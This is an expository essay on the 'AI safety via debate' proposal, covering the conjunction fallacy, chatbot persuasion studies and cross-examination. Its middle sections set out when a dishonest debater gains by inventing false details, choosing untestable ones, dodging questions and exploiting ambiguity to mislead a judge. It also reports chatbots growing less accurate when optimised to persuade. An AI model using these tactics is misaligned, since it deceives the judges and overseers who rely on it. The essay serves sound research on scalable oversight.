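# Added detail as a liability for a dishonest AI debater under cross-examination

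## AI debate, cross-examination and the case against embellishment

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check by themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which wins. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell. One argument for expecting this is that details make a liar's false account more believable, but each one is also another claim that an opponent can show to be false.

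### The debate game

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, where they cannot do the task, by rating the system's attempts. Ratings stop being useful when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but the rater may be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound, in which case someone has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues saw a debate between two competing systems as the natural limit of this sequence. In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

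1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses.

The judge follows plain instructions, such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debates are used to train the system. After training, it can give only its opening answer, in the hope that a system that has learned to win debates will open with an answer it could defend.

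The rules do not force anyone to lie, and both debaters may give the same answer. But experimenters usually assign the roles, partly because human players may be inclined to tell the truth whatever the incentives. The honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a wrong one. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well should become honest.

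The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They describe this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone.

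Counting problems show clearly how added detail can expose a dishonest debater. Suppose the debater claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The rules then require a separate count for each half of the range. There are 15 primes up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so if the debater's two counts add up to 26, at least one must be wrong. Say the debater gives 15 for the lower half and 11 for the upper. The opponent disputes the 11, so the debater has to split that range as well. After a few more rounds, they are disputing a single number, perhaps 91, which the dishonest debater must call prime. The judge only needs to check that 91 is 7 times 13. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for ranges far too large for anyone to list, where the judge still only has to do some addition and subtraction and one final check.

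Each figure the liar gives is a detail, meaning a specific claim that could be true or false on its own, and the liar cannot avoid giving it. In an ordinary account, such as a wrong answer about who broke a window, the details do not have to add up as they do in a wrong count, and the liar has much more freedom to choose which ones to give.

The game also differs from competitive debating between people, where a side loses marks for leaving an opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough to lose the debate, even for a debater who made several arguments. This keeps debates short, because the honest debater can address only the most contentious point. They suspect that human judges might find the rule unintuitive, since a judge who has seen a weak argument refuted may be tempted to keep believing a more emotionally convincing one.

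In the 2018 paper's one formal experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, did not. Each program named a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% if the liar did not have to name its digit in advance. This supports the central claim in a narrow setting. It bears only slightly on embellishment, because the debaters could not invent pixels and the liar could deceive only by choosing which real ones to show.

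Debates in language give a liar more ways to mislead, including by being vague, so later versions of the game added cross-examination. As a lawyer might question the other side's witness about the details of their testimony, a debater can question its opponent about a specific claim. Often the question is put to separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another, so a debater without a settled story risks contradicting itself.

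### The conjunction rule and the conjunction fallacy

The case against embellishment starts from elementary probability. A statement that joins several claims with "and" is a conjunction, and each of the claims is a conjunct. The whole is true only if every conjunct is true. For any two claims A and B, therefore,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A and B together can never be more likely than A alone, because A holds in every situation where both hold. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody stole a missing parcel, and a 50% chance that the neighbour did it if it was stolen, then the chance that the neighbour stole it is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. An account with ten details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 35% chance of being entirely true.

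People often judge a more detailed story to be more probable, even though adding detail cannot make it so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a sketch of a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. Training helped somewhat. On a version of the problem that used a rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

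Adding a cause or motive can also make a claim seem more likely. In another of their experiments, participants read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of participants ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. The added motive rules out every other reason for the killing, so it can only make the finding less probable.

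Expertise did not remove the effect either. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Their average estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version, much like a debate judge who hears the embellished account without the plain one for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman noted that an attorney who fills in an unknown motive with a guess may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, although the guess can only lower the probability that the whole case is true.

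Critics objected that participants may have misread the questions, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". The chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews three decades of experiments that tried to rule out such misreadings. The original error rates were somewhat inflated, but the fallacy can still affect more than half of judgments when the wording is careful and the scenario is suitable.

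The same chapter helps explain which details persuade. In one experiment, participants learned that a person, O., had a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Most people considered owning an umbrella more likely than giving music lessons, yet 83% of those who wrongly chose a conjunction picked the one with music lessons. The apparent support that the violin degree gave to the detail influenced them more than the detail's own probability. A dishonest debater who wants to sound convincing would therefore do best to add details that fit what the judge already knows.

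The wording of a question also affects whether people judge the more detailed description to be more common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% did.

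Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, turned these findings into advice in the essay *Burdensome Details*. He argues that people should "feel every added detail as a burden" and consider the details of a story one at a time, asking how anyone could know each one. He also recommends adding improbabilities together, where intuition tends to average them. For example, two independent claims with chances of one in two (1 bit of improbability) and one in sixteen (4 bits) have one chance in 32 (5 bits) of both being true. He points out that evidence for one part of a story does not support the whole story merely because the parts are presented together.

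### The argument from added detail

Yudkowsky's remedy relies on the listener's own vigilance, which the experiments give little reason to trust. In a debate, the opponent also has a motive to be vigilant. Embellishment means making an account more convincing by adding details that the answer does not need. When a dishonest debater embellishes, the new detail makes the account more plausible to the judge, but it is also another claim that must be true for the whole account to be true, and the opponent can try to show that it is false. An honest opponent needs to expose only one lie. Once the judge sees that one detail is false, the judge knows that the account as a whole is false and has a reason to doubt the debater's other claims. A dishonest debater who lost often enough in this way would learn to leave such details out, which would make its story less persuasive.

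The conjunction rule applies to truthful accounts as well as false ones, so it does not by itself show that added detail hurts a dishonest debater more than an honest one. To a judge who knows nothing of the matter, ten honest details make an account as improbable as ten invented ones. But true details should survive a fair test under cross-examination, and invented ones may not. The argument therefore depends on an opponent who can test the details against evidence the judge will trust, within the rules and time of the debate. Even then, refuting a detail may take more effort than inventing it, and the judge may run out of time before the refutation is complete.

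Refuting a detail is also different from refuting an answer. In the parcel example, proof that the neighbour was abroad all week would rule out the neighbour as the thief. But it would lower the probability that somebody stole the parcel only from 60% to about 43%, because theft by another person accounts for 0.3 of the remaining 0.7 probability. If the dishonest debater had claimed only that the parcel was stolen, the neighbour would have been an embellishment, and losing that detail would have weakened the answer without refuting it. The argument that added detail is a liability is strongest for details whose falsity would undermine the answer itself.

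### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues give an example in which all of this works in the honest debater's favour. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the human judge does not see. The debaters talk to the judge freely and may lie. They can draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean, and each may reveal one pixel during the debate. A revealed pixel is always genuine.

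In the example, the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing that the picture shows a dog, so he can't concede the eye. He says instead that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of grass. This explains the colour but commits Bob to much more. A blade of grass is long and thin, so Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain the missing green, and his explanation will have further consequences for the pixels nearby. The debate continues until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob can't think of a plausible reply, at which point Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

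Alice and Bob can each reveal only one pixel, but the debate can use more evidence than that because Alice can state the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel to prove it, and if he declines to, he has in effect admitted that she is right. Most of the benefit of checking therefore comes from Bob's ability to check, even when he doesn't use it.

Bob's blade of grass is so vulnerable because both debaters can see every pixel around it in the picture, Bob cannot change those pixels to suit his story, and the judge will believe any pixel that Alice reveals. Few questions outside image games come with such a complete record.

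The evidence from the game itself is thin, because Irving and colleagues played it only informally. They report that lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play, and that the honest debater usually won, but they give no win rate and left formal experiments to future work. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that presented the same proposal to a general audience, adds that the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. They did this to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to construct a detailed lie. The honest side still tended to win, but some of the liar's trouble came from how slowly people invent details, and an AI system that can compose a consistent story in seconds might not have that trouble.

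Bob brought up the blade of grass because Alice's claim about the eye left him needing to explain a patch of green, not to make the dog more vivid, so it is not quite an embellishment either. The example shows how an opponent can force a liar into details and then use them against him. A liar who can choose how much to say is in an easier position, because he can weigh what a detail is likely to add against the chance that somebody will catch it.

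## Weighing what a false detail gains against what it risks

### What details gain when nobody answers

Much of the evidence on how well details persuade comes from conversations in which nobody argued the other side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 AI systems and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of it. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

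The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots different instructions. Some told stories, some appealed to the listener's moral values, and some concentrated on facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model to identify every claim that a fact-checker could look up, 466,769 in total, and rate its accuracy. On a sample of messages, its results agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Instructions that led chatbots to make more claims also made them more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very weak or almost perfect. The researchers varied the instructions,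 not the number of claims, so some of the effect may come from other changes that a chatbot makes when it has to supply facts.

The most persuasive chatbots were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. In these, the chatbots made 22.1 fact-checkable claims on average, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This works out at between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation among the 500, compared with about one overall.

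Selecting for persuasion had a similar effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second AI system to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and had some chatbots send only that reply. Among the open-source systems, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and about one more claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked these chatbots to embellish. Training debaters to win could have the same effect if nothing in the debate penalises false details.

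However, the inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one system to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness after accounting for the total number of claims. A false detail therefore seems to be about as persuasive as a true one. False details are useful to a dishonest debater because it can always invent more, whereas there may be few true details that support a wrong answer.

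A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in arguing for positions on ten UK policy questions. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI systems did no better than coached debaters.

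Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. With just 13 averages, that difference is weak evidence that accuracy does not matter. The listeners' ratings are further evidence, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

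The study does not settle why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or people may treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would be especially bad for an honest debater, because refuting one claim out of 37 would leave the impression of a strong case mostly intact.

The listeners in both studies heard one side and gave their opinion of a policy, whereas a debate judge hears two sides and has to choose between answers. Judges also often read a debate without taking part in it, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same AI system.

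A judge also knows that each debater is trying to win, which may reduce the effect further. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that used the same fact-heavy approach. It shifted their views by 12.6 points without a warning, but by only 6.3 points if they first saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made no appreciable difference. The order to hide its aim may have made people more suspicious than a judge would be of an ordinary debater, so the reduction in a debate could be smaller.

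### Trivial details in court

Research on mock jurors is closer to debate because the jurors hear two witnesses who contradict each other. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave participants written summaries of court cases. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the relative amount of detail on each side influenced which witnesses participants believed and how negligent they thought each party had been. In a criminal case about a robbery and murder, more detail from the prosecution's witness influenced judgments of guilt. Some participants reasoned that a witness who gave more details must also remember the offender better.

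The same two researchers published further experiments in 1989 on details that had no bearing on the verdict. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes one in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence witness said it was somebody else. The defence witness mentioned that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the added detail had no significant effect on judgments of guilt. When she was asked and said she could not remember them, 47% of the mock jurors who had heard the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who had heard the detailed one.

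The jurors seem to have taken remembering snacks well as a sign of remembering faces well, which may be a mistake. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details.

Suppose a dishonest debater invents a detail about what the culprit was carrying. An honest debater who disputes it may be asked what the culprit was really carrying and have to admit that they don't know. The judge may then conclude that the dishonest debater knows more about the whole affair. An unsuccessful challenge can therefore make a false detail more useful to the dishonest debater than if everyone had ignored it.

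Trivial detail does not reliably help a witness. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, gave 283 students a summary of a convenience store robbery and found that a witness who gave details, whether typical or unusual, received better ratings if the opposing witness gave none. But Bell also mentions four 1994 studies in which minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty.

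### A model of one false detail

A false detail harms a liar only if the opponent knows that it is false, can show this to the judge, and the judge counts it against the liar's answer. A simple model can set this risk against the gain. It is illustrative, and the values in it are chosen for convenience. It uses four quantities:

- *w* is the liar's chance of winning without the detail.
- *g* is the amount the detail adds to that chance if nobody refutes it.
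- *q* is the chance that the opponent knows the detail is false and can show this to the judge.
- *l* is the chance that the judge then counts the refuted detail against the answer, in which case the liar loses.

The detail loses the debate with probability *ql*. Otherwise, the liar wins with probability *w* + *g*. The liar's overall chance of winning is therefore (1 − *ql*)(*w* + *g*), and adding the detail pays when

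(1 − *ql*)(*w* + *g*) > *w*,

which is the same as

*ql* < *g*/(*w* + *g*).

Suppose the liar would win half of debates without the detail, and the detail adds four percentage points (*w* = 0.50 and *g* = 0.04). The threshold is then 0.04/0.54, or about 7.4%. If a refuted detail always loses the debate (*l* = 1), the liar should include it only if the opponent would refute it less than about once in every 13 or 14 debates. The threshold is this low because the liar risks a 50% chance of winning to gain only four points.

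The deterrent weakens as *l* falls. If the judge counts only half of refuted details against the answer, a false detail helps the debater on balance until *q* reaches 14.8%. *l* may well be low, because an answer can often remain believable after one of its details is refuted, just as the parcel could still have been stolen even though the neighbour had an alibi. If *l* is below 7.4%, then by the formula the detail helps even when the opponent refutes it every time.

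That last result is too favorable to the liar, because the formula counts the gain from a refuted detail if the judge overlooks the lie. If refutation always cancels the gain, the detail is worth adding when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *lw*). For *l* = 0.5 this threshold is 13.8%, almost the same as before, but a detail that the opponent is certain to refute is no longer worth adding.

The size of *g* matters just as much. If a judge's suspicion halved it to 0.02, as the warning halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the threshold would drop from 7.4% to 3.8%. In the mock trial, by contrast, the snacks raised the share of jurors who voted to acquit from 53% to 94%. Treating those figures as win rates gives *w* = 0.53 and *g* = 0.41, so a liar could gain from adding the detail at a risk of up to about 44%. The 0.30 points per claim from the 2025 chatbot experiments can't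 be used to estimate *g* because they measure movement on an opinion scale rather than debates won.

A liar with a weak case also has less to lose. With *g* still at 0.04, the threshold is 4.8% for a liar who would otherwise win 80% of debates, but 16.7% for one who would win only 20%. Liars therefore have more reason to risk a false detail in a debate format that defeats most of them, although they would still lose most of the time.

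### Adding several details

Most embellished accounts contain more than one false detail. Suppose the liar adds five, each worth four points, and a single refutation loses the debate (*l* = 1). If the opponent's chance of refuting each detail is independent of the others, all five survive with probability (1 − *q*)⁵, and the liar's chance of winning is

(1 − *q*)⁵(*w* + 5*g*).

With *q* = 0.10, this is 0.59 × 0.70, or about 41%, so the embellishment lowers the liar's chances by nine points. With *q* = 0.02, it is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 63%, a gain of 13 points. The liar breaks even when *q* is about 0.065. The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 experiments made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. An opponent with a 10% chance of refuting each claim would have about an even chance of refuting at least one.

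These results depend on the details being independent, and in a coherent story they often are not. Suppose a liar says that the neighbour took the parcel, and then describes the neighbour's coat, the time of day, the car parked outside and a wave to the postman. Proof that the neighbour was abroad would refute all of this, but without that proof the opponent may be unable to refute any of it. If the opponent will refute either all five details or none, the liar runs the risk *q* once instead of five times, and the chance of winning is (1 − *q*)(*w* + 5*g*). Even with *q* = 0.10 this is 63%, and adding the details improves the liar's chances as long as *q* is below about 29%.

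A liar would therefore benefit from attaching many details to one claim that the opponent probably cannot test. This benefit is limited, because related details can give the opponent several ways to discover the same lie. For instance, the postman might remember that nobody waved, even if nobody could say where the neighbour was. The value of *q* would then be higher for the whole group of details than for any one of them.

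The model so far also assumes that every new detail adds as much as the last. That can't hold for long, because a thirteenth detail worth four points would take the liar's chance of winning above 100%. The 2026 study suggests that each added claim gains less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so on their fitted line, going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. The unrestricted AI systems were 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted ones, which on this scale implies that a thirteenth claim adds about 0.30 points and a thirty-seventh about 0.10. Before coaching, the elite debaters made only about three fact-checkable claims per conversation, roughly a twelfth of the AI systems' total, and still had nearly two-thirds of the systems' persuasive effect.

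Suppose the gains level off, so that the first detail adds four points and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Five details then add 7.75 points in total instead of 20. With *q* = 0.02 and independent details, the liar does best by adding two, which gives a 54% chance of winning. Adding five lowers it to 52%. Levelling off therefore limits how many details a liar should add, but the first one or two can still raise the chance of winning.

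The table gives the liar's chance of winning with five false details under each set of assumptions. Without them it would be 50%.

| Assumptions about the five details | *q* = 0.10 | *q* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each adding four points | 41% | 63% |
| Stand or fall together, each adding four points | 63% | 69% |
| Independent, each adding half as much as the last | 34% | 52% |
| Stand or fall together, each adding half as much as the last | 52% | 57% |

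When an opponent can refute one detail in ten (*q* = 0.10), a liar still gains by adding false details if they all depend on the same claim, but not if they are separate.

The honest debater can add details too, and true ones should carry little risk. Suppose the honest debater gives five true details that are as persuasive as the liar's false ones, again worth four points each. A liar who adds nothing now wins only 30% of the time. Adding five independent false details would bring this back to 50% if they all survived. With the chance of refutation included, the liar wins 45% of the time at *q* = 0.02 and just under 30% at *q* = 0.10. At the higher risk, embellishing lowered the liar's win rate by nine points when the honest debater added no details, but now it barely lowers it. The honest debater's details therefore hurt the liar's chances whether or not the liar embellishes, but they also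 make embellishing more tempting.

These calculations give every false detail the same chance of refutation, but a liar can choose which ones to invent. Suppose the opponent has a 20% chance of refuting each detail in one half of those the liar might use, and a 1% chance for each detail in the other half. The average is 10.5%, high enough that five independent details chosen at random would reduce the liar's chance of winning to about 40%. A liar who could tell which details were safer would use five of those and win about 67% of the time. An opponent who can refute many details will therefore not deter embellishment if the liar can avoid those details and still tell a persuasive story.

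## Getting the debater to commit to specifics

An opponent can refute a detail only if the debater has stated it definitely. Suppose a liar claims that the neighbour took the parcel "some time in the afternoon". Proof that the neighbour was at the dentist at three o'clock does not contradict this. It would contradict a claim that the theft happened at three, unless the liar could then say it meant that the parcel arrived at three. But vagueness also makes an account less persuasive. In the mock trial, the defence witness won far more acquittals by naming the snacks than by mentioning "a few store items". A liar would therefore prefer to be specific when making its case and vague when an opponent attacks it.

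### Dodging questions

Human debaters turned out to be good at this. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran between people in the second half of 2019. One debater was honest and the other dishonest, and the judge knew less about the subject than either. The debaters stood in for AI systems. If a layperson's way of rewarding a physicist doesn't produce truthful answers, it probably won't work on a system that knows more physics than anyone.

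The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters could reliably get right, with one clear answer but no single argument that settled it. The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate. The team set it this high because it wanted honesty to have a large, systematic advantage rather than a small edge detectable only with statistics.

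In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then tried capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable.

The dishonest debaters often avoided the questions that would have exposed them. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant, then changed the subject with a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which questions still needed an answer, and in many debates both sides ended up repeating their best points. Some dishonest debaters also broke down the problem in a misleading way before their opponents could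 offer a breakdown, so that each of their later claims could be true while the whole argument led to the wrong answer.

The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one of the disputed claims. After several rounds, the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This format makes it harder to change the subject, but each argument is limited to 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could exploit the ambiguity of such short statements.

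### The ambiguity trick

Suppose a liar wants to prove Y, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. The liar words X so that it has two reasonable meanings:

- X1 is true but does not imply Y.
- X2 implies Y but is false.

A dishonest debater can argue for Y from a claim X that could mean either X1 or X2. If the opponent disputes X, the debater says X meant X1. If the opponent accepts X but disputes that it implies Y, the debater says X meant X2. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the debater only has to defend one step at a time.

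One dishonest debater used this trick on a question about an iceberg with air trapped inside. They argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But the air bubble no longer pushes any water aside, so the water level does not rise. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase.

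An honest debater can try to explain this to the judge, but the explanation has to fit in a few hundred characters and refer back to an earlier round. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, and they expected the problem to be much worse for concepts less familiar than volume. The judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also have to describe complicated things briefly and will sometimes be ambiguous.

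The trick suits embellishment. The claim "A witness saw the neighbour carrying the parcel" sounds damning. If the opponent shows that the witness saw only a brown box, the liar can say that it meant a parcel of that kind, and the judge may still think of the neighbour as someone seen with the goods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, calls the general problem path-dependent lying. A liar can treat a statement as true if the debate goes one way and as false if it goes another. This gives the liar more freedom than an honest debater, who has to give the same answer either way.

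### Questioning a copy

The trick works because the liar knows which half of the argument is under attack before explaining what X meant. Cross-examination removes this knowledge. Under the 2019 rules, it works as follows:

1. A debater makes a claim, and the system keeps a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent chooses the claim and writes a question about it in up to 200 characters.
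3. The copy, which knows nothing about what has happened since, answers in up to 200 characters.
4. The opponent can put the question to further copies, perhaps ten times in all, and choose which answer to use.
5. In place of an ordinary argument, the opponent shows the judge the question and the chosen answer.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge wastes no time on questions that lead nowhere. A debater that is a language model is easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a debate can use the same model with the earlier messages removed from its input.

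In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater disputes that the water must spill over. If the copy says yes, the honest debater disputes that the whole iceberg sinks, since the air escapes. The copy has to choose without knowing which claim the honest debater will attack, and either answer leaves one of them indefensible.

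The liar could also let its copies give different answers, but then the honest debater can show the judge two that contradict each other. If each copy were equally likely to choose either meaning, ten tries would almost certainly produce both. If the liar instead keeps its copies consistent, the honest debater can look for the flaw in the story they share.

Barnes and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. A liar claims a false final state for a long computation whose state at any moment, meaning everything in its memory, is too large for the judge to read. An honest debater would like to ask for the state halfway through and dispute whichever half contains a mistake, as in the prime-counting example. But the liar can describe the halfway state only roughly, then switch between a version that follows from the start and another that leads to the false ending. With cross-examination,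 the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar from the start of the debate for any single digit of that state. If the copies answer consistently, the liar has in effect written down the whole computation, and the honest debater can narrow the dispute to one wrong step.

Cross-examination extends debate from the complexity class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long just to write down. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They also assume that the honest debater knows how the liar's copies would answer, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making the two debaters copies of the same system. However, two copies that have prepared opposite cases may not know each other's plans that well.

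The evidence from actual debates is weaker. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they give no win rate. They also had to devise substitutes for cross-examination when the debaters were human, since nobody can copy a person as they were earlier in the debate. One was to return to the point where a debater first used the disputed term, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. This needs some good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. Another was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and any notes on what the debater meant. Barnes and Christiano note in *Debate update* that this rewards debaters for writing down clearly what they mean. By December 2020, when they wrote that update, they considered cross-examination a solution to ambiguity, but not to arguments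 too large for either debater to check.

Letting an opponent choose which answer to show could also hurt an honest debater. If the debater's copies misread a question one time in 20, an opponent who asks it ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer, which it could present as a contradiction. One reader of the write-up worried that two honest people might answer a deliberately obscure question differently. Showing the judge every answer to the chosen question could reduce this risk, because the judge could tell one slip in ten from an even split.

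The judge also has to know what to do with a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to vote against a debater if there was compelling evidence that it had lied or misled them. A later experiment with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), dropped the rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, partly because judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. A judge can tell from two quoted answers that the copies disagreed, but not whether the disagreement was deliberate or matters to the question.

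### The value of naming an answer in advance

The earliest measurement of how much commitment hurts a liar's chances comes from the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues ran it under two sets of rules. In one, the liar named a wrong digit before either debater revealed a pixel, and won only if the judge found that digit more likely than the true one. In the other, the liar named no digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one. The debaters revealed four or six pixels in all. The table gives the percentage of debates the honest debater won.

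| Pixels revealed | Who went first | Liar named no digit | Liar named a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest side | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest side | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Having to name a digit cut the liar's average win rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six. The liar did worse because it could no longer change its lie to suit the pixels already shown. A poor choice of digit can't explain the drop, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Having to name a digit also reduced the advantage of moving last. With four pixels, the honest side did 17.4 points better by going second when the liar could change its digit, but only 2.9 points better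 when it could not.

The experiment is an easy case for debate because the judge can trust that every revealed pixel is genuine. But the debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest debater could not show an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why the dishonest debater succeeded mostly when claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8.

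The judge can trust that the copy really gave a quoted answer in cross-examination, just as the judge can trust a pixel, but the answer itself may be false. The quote is therefore good evidence that a debater has changed its story, and much weaker evidence about what happened to the parcel. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where debating whether the coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the result. A liar who commits fully to "heads" and never changes the answer still can't be refuted.

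The large gains from naming a digit may not carry over to ordinary debates, because experimenters often assign each side an answer, as the 2023 study did. The liar is then already committed to an answer but can still change the supporting story, because an assigned answer such as "the neighbour stole it" does not specify the time, the coat or the car.

### Contradictions between details

Once a debater has committed to several details, an opponent can compare them with one another as well as with outside evidence. An account with *k* details contains

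*k*(*k* − 1)/2

pairs, because each detail pairs with *k* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Five details make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. The eleventh detail adds only one more claim for the opponent to check against the world, but ten more pairs that might conflict.

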